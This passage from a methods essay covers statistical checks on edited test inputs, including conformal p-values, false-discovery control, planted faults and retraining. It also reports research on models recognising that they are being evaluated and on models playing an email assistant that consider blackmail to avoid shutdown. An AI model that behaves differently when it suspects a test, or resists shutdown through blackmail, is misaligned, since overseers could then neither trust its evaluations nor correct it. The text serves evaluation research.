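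How clearly a model shows, unprompted, that it knows it is being tested can differ greatly from how well it identifies tests when asked. In one of their experiments, a judge model rated Opus 4.7's unprompted awareness on a scale from 0 to 1. Heavy revision lowered the average rating from 0.19 to under 0.01, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so Opus 4.7 still identified 89% of the tests when asked. The two measures can also rank models differently. Souly and colleagues found that the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the sabotage tests.

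One reason for the gap may be that tests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations as suspicious. If half of all conversations are tests, as in the paired comparison, 90% of the flagged ones are tests. If only one in 1,000 is a test, fewer than 1% of the flagged ones are, and the model would usually be right to behave normally. But the proportion of tests depends on the situation. Among conversations in which an AI system discovers that it can block its own shutdown, tests may well outnumber real cases, and a model that has learned this can flag such a conversation as a test even if the simulation has no flaws.

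## Thresholds, controls and edits selected by their score

Win rates, perplexities and embedding distances are on different scales, and none has a built-in threshold for rejecting an edit. Ranking an edited input's score among the scores of natural inputs puts any of these measures on a common scale.

### The conformal p-value

The tester scores n natural inputs and the edited one with the same scorer, then calculates

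p = (1 + number of natural inputs scoring at least as strangely) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 natural inputs have scores at least as unusual as the edited input's, the conformal p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Both the 10 and the 1,000 include the edited input itself, so with 999 natural inputs the p-value cannot fall below 0.001.

If the edited input came from the same source as the natural ones, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It would have a 1% chance of being among the ten strangest, so a tester who rejects inputs with p ≤ 0.01 will reject about 1% of natural ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's cut-off at the 99th percentile is roughly the same rule. The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any score. Even random scores would give the right false-alarm rate, though they could not distinguish edited inputs from natural ones.

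The argument requires the natural inputs and the tested one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *ConfHit* (2026) adds that the score must be trained independently of the natural inputs used for the ranking. A scorer tends to give better scores to inputs it was trained on, so if those inputs were reused for the ranking, sound edits would look unusual by comparison.

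The choice of natural inputs also determines what p measures, so the tester should again compare images edited to show cows on beaches with real photos of cows on beaches, which are scarce. With 50 such photos, p cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 would never reject an edited image.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of natural inputs a tester might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the rate for a single set. With 999 inputs and a threshold of 0.01, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, so the true rate usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. A tester who reuses an unlucky set will have too many false alarms in every test. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of possible sets, such as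 90%. With 1,000 natural inputs, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Many edits at once

A p-value threshold of 0.01 will reject about ten of 1,000 sound edits by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of sound edits among the rejected ones to a chosen level α. Given m p-values, the tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k edits with the smallest p-values.

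This needs a large set of natural inputs. With 1,000 edits, 999 natural inputs and α = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so k must be at least 10. The procedure rejects nothing unless at least 10 edits have stranger scores than every natural input, or at least 20 have stranger scores than all but one, and so on.

The p-values are not independent, because the tester compares every edit with the same natural inputs. If that set happens to contain few strange inputs, all the edits look stranger. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average, but that Fisher's test, which combines the p-values into a single verdict on all the edits, gives too many false alarms. Any two p-values have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of natural inputs, but the effect builds up over many edits. With three times as many edits as natural inputs,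 a test meant to give 5% false alarms gives 20.5%. With equal numbers, their formula gives about 12%. They also provide a corrected version of Fisher's test.

### What a pass is worth

A p-value threshold limits how often a tester rejects sound edits. How often the tester accepts damaged edits depends on the detector's power, the share of damaged edits it rejects. If 200 of 1,000 edits are damaged, and the detector rejects 30% of those and 1% of the sound ones, then 140 of the 932 accepted edits are damaged.

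| Edits | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 damaged | 60 | 140 |
| 800 sound | 8 | 792 |

Of the 932 accepted edits, 140 (15%) are damaged, compared with 20% before the check. Eliminating false alarms would reduce this share only to 14.9%, while raising the check's power to 90% would reduce it to 2.5%.

Damaged edits can account for most of a measured effect even if they make up only 15% of the accepted edits. If sound edits lower the probability of "cow" by 0.05 on average and damaged ones by 0.45, the accepted edits lower it by 0.11 on average, more than twice the true effect.

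A tester who knows the detector's false-alarm rate and its detection rate for damaged edits can estimate what share of edits are damaged without identifying which ones. Here the detector rejected 6.8% of all edits. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 5.8 percentage points, and dividing that by the 29-point difference between the two rates gives 20%, which is the correct share.

Testers can also reverse the test, so that an edit is presumed damaged unless there is enough evidence that it is natural. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes a general method for selecting items that have a wanted property. When applied to edits, the method ranks each edit among inputs known to be damaged and gives it a small p-value if it looks more natural than nearly all of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects the edits to accept, keeping the expected share of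 damaged edits among them at or below a chosen level.

A weak score now makes the tester lose usable edits but does not let many damaged ones through. With 1,000 edits and a level of 5%, for example, the tester can accept edits at p ≤ 0.01 only if at least 200 edits have p-values that low. If nobody is certain which reference inputs are damaged, the tester can use estimated labels instead of known ones. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) takes this approach, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

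### Deliberately damaged inputs

To measure power, a tester can plant known faults in natural inputs and count how many the detector rejects. The planted faults need to resemble the ones the editing tool makes, because power can differ greatly between kinds of fault.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered a random half of a set of reasoning texts, the working that some language models write before answering. They then asked four open-weight models whether each text had been changed. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. Models that were not warned about possible changes performed at chance.

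In another experiment, the researchers told the models what kind of change to look for and asked them to locate it. The models located an inserted, irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. When the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the previous one, accuracy at detecting a change fell far below 50%. A tester who had inserted only irrelevant steps would therefore have greatly overestimated how well these models detect subtler faults.

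For pictures, a tester could plant outlines of several widths, blurred patches and misplaced shadows, and report the power for each. The precision of each estimate depends on the number of planted faults. If a detector rejects 30 of 100, its true power could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. The tester should also repeat the measurement for each scorer, since even two versions of Gemma reacted very differently to the same mask markers.

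### Natural pairs

A detector may respond to the feature that the tester changed on purpose, so testing for false alarms requires a separate control. One such control is a natural pair, two unedited inputs that differ in that feature, such as photographs of the same cow in a pasture and on a beach.

Suppose the detector rejects 1% of ordinary cow photographs but 12% of real photographs of cows on beaches. In the earlier example, it would then reject 96 of the 800 sound edits along with 60 damaged ones, so most of the rejected edits would be sound. Small samples also limit this control. If the detector rejects none of 50 real beach photographs, the tester can conclude only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 6%.

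Natural pairs also show how much the output changes between unedited photographs. If the probability of "cow" falls by 0.30 between the real photographs and by 0.32 between originals and edits, damage from editing probably contributes little. If it falls by 0.60 after editing, the change in scenery doesn't explain half of the drop. The comparison is less reliable when the paired photographs differ in more than the scenery, as they often do.

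### Discarding improbable edits

Discarding the edits that fail a threshold can bias the result. A strong edit changes the feature more than a weak one and usually moves the input further from its original. If the score depends on that distance, the filter removes the strongest edits, which test the model hardest.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 flawless edits to the scenery behind a cow. Half add a strip of sand and lower the probability of "cow" by 0.05, while the other half replace the whole pasture and lower it by 0.40, so the average drop is 0.225. If a filter discards 10% of the weak edits and 80% of the strong ones, 450 weak and 100 strong edits remain, with an average drop of 0.11. The classifier then appears about half as dependent on scenery as it is.

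Comparing edits of similar strength avoids most of this bias, as does ranking each edit among natural inputs that already have the changed feature. The tester can also report the result with and without the filter. If the two agree, the choice of threshold matters little. If they differ, the cause could be either damage from the edits or the filter's removal of strong edits, and the natural pairs can help show which.

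### Searching for edits that score well

Many editing tools generate several versions of an edit and keep the one with the best score. Theis warns that the weaknesses of a realism score often appear only when someone optimizes it. A score that guides a search has to penalise any unrealistic input the search might reach, whereas a detector only has to recognise a limited set of flaws.

In a simple model, each candidate's score is its true naturalness plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best score among 100 candidates will be about 3.5 above average, and half of that advantage will be error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the best score will be about 5.6 above average, but four-fifths of the advantage will be error.

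In this model the chosen edit is still more natural than a typical candidate, although its score overstates the improvement. Real scores can have much larger errors on particular kinds of input, and a search may find mainly those inputs. In an extreme case, Franca and Tong's incoherent list of common words scored almost as well as real text.

Choosing among candidates also reduces the detector's power. Suppose a tool generates five candidate edits of a picture, all of them damaged, and the detector rejects 30% of damaged edits. If its decisions are independent, it will reject all five only 0.2% of the time, so the tool will nearly always find a damaged edit that passes. The 30% figure is correct for a single edit but greatly overstates the detector's power when the tool can try again.

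A tester should therefore measure the score's power to detect damaged edits using damaged edits that have been through the same selection. It also helps to check the final edits with a score that was not used in the search, though the two scores may share a weakness. A good score does not protect against manipulated models like those of Slack and colleagues.

### Do strange edits mislead?

These precautions are worthwhile only if edits with bad scores are more likely to give a false picture of the model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *Thought Branches*, a study of models playing an email assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and has information it could use for blackmail. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern.

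Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For the rest, the researchers sampled many continuations from the model at the insertion point and kept ones with the intended meaning. The table, which includes a whistleblowing scenario and a set of mathematics problems, gives the share of insertions after which the model continued as if nothing had been added.

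| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The differences in the models' final decisions were larger. Sentences from elsewhere hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced them by up to 100%. A tester who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that expressing doubt does not affect these decisions. Unnatural edits hid an effect here, whereas damage in the cow example exaggerates the model's dependence on a feature. A bad score therefore doesn't show whether the measured effect is too large or too small.

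Naturalness may not be the only cause, because the sentences also differed in content. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the plan before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. The results in mathematics were also partly reversed, with the models ignoring resampled sentences most often.

In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues let an AI agent use the model's token probabilities when it wrote the insertions, but the insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences. They conclude that matching the model's own distribution matters more than raw token probability.

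Text taken from elsewhere can still have a strong effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When about 90% of the reasoning was transplanted, the model preferred the action that reasoning had originally led to in 68.9% of 396 cases, compared with 98.5% in controls where prompt and reasoning agreed. The mismatch weakened the reasoning's influence but left most of it intact. A long passage may have more influence than a single sentence.

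Models can also perform well on very strange inputs and badly on ordinary-looking ones. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They filled a step with random characters, replaced it with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, or inserted a false fact. The models usually still reached the right answer. Fluent paraphrases that preserved the meaning reduced accuracy most consistently.

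The paraphrases seem to have done harm by removing expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in untouched reasoning, 6.8% of paraphrased sentences, and 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote after the paraphrase. The paraphrases are not quite comparable with most other changes, because they rewrote all the reasoning up to that point rather than one step. In science and logic problems, the unrelated text and random characters did the most damage.

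The researchers did not calculate naturalness scores, but almost any language model would assign random characters a much higher perplexity than a fluent paraphrase. A filter based on perplexity would probably have discarded edits that the models handled well in mathematics and kept the ones that impaired their reasoning. Strange text can still affect a model that recovers in its final answer. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by at least 53% on average in every model, so a tester measuring length would have found a large effect.

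The link between score and behaviour thus depends on the model, the task and the measured output. A tester can check it in a particular test by comparing the edits with natural pairs. Suppose the real photographs show a drop of 0.30, edits with good scores a drop of 0.32, and edits with bad scores a drop of 0.55. In that case, the score separates misleading edits from the rest. If both groups of edits show a drop of about 0.30, the tester has no reason to discard either.

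### Retraining on altered inputs

Instead of measuring how far an edited input lies from the training distribution, a tester can change the distribution to include such inputs. Hooker and colleagues call their version RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It tests methods that rank the pixels of a picture by their importance to a classifier:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 50%, with an average colour in both sets.
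3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger drop counts in favour of the ranking.

After retraining, the average colour is a normal part of the training pictures, so its unfamiliarity can no longer explain a drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

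In photographs, most of the basic ranking methods the study tested did no better than removing pixels at random. The procedure takes a lot of compute, since the study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

The main objection to retraining, which Hase and colleagues also raised, is that it tests a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by their pasture, and a tester covers the pasture in every picture and retrains. The new network may learn to recognise the animals instead and be just as accurate. The tester would know that the pictures contain enough information without the pasture, but the original classifier would still fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point about ROAR, which it describes as more a guide to the dataset's key features than a measurement of a particular model.

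Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this inference can fail. Suppose a picture has two pixels and its label equals the first. One ranking puts either pixel on top, depending on the model it describes, so removing the top pixel sometimes leaves the label visible. Another ranking puts the first pixel on top for every model. Removing that pixel always hides the label, so this ranking gets the better ROAR result although it contains no information about the model.

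The same thing happens with real pictures. Blurring an importance map cannot add information about the classifier, but when Song and colleagues blurred maps and ran ROAR again, retrained accuracy was lower in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. This is probably because blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches, which are harder to infer from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels removed were 71% accurate, compared with 28% when the removed half formed a single rectangle. A researcher who optimized importance maps for ROAR could therefore end up with blurrier maps that explain the classifier no better.

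A tester can answer their question by retraining when the retrained network is the one people will use. A tester who receives a finished model can rely only on the kinds of edit its developers included in training, such as covering part of the input, because retraining on other kinds would mean testing a different model.
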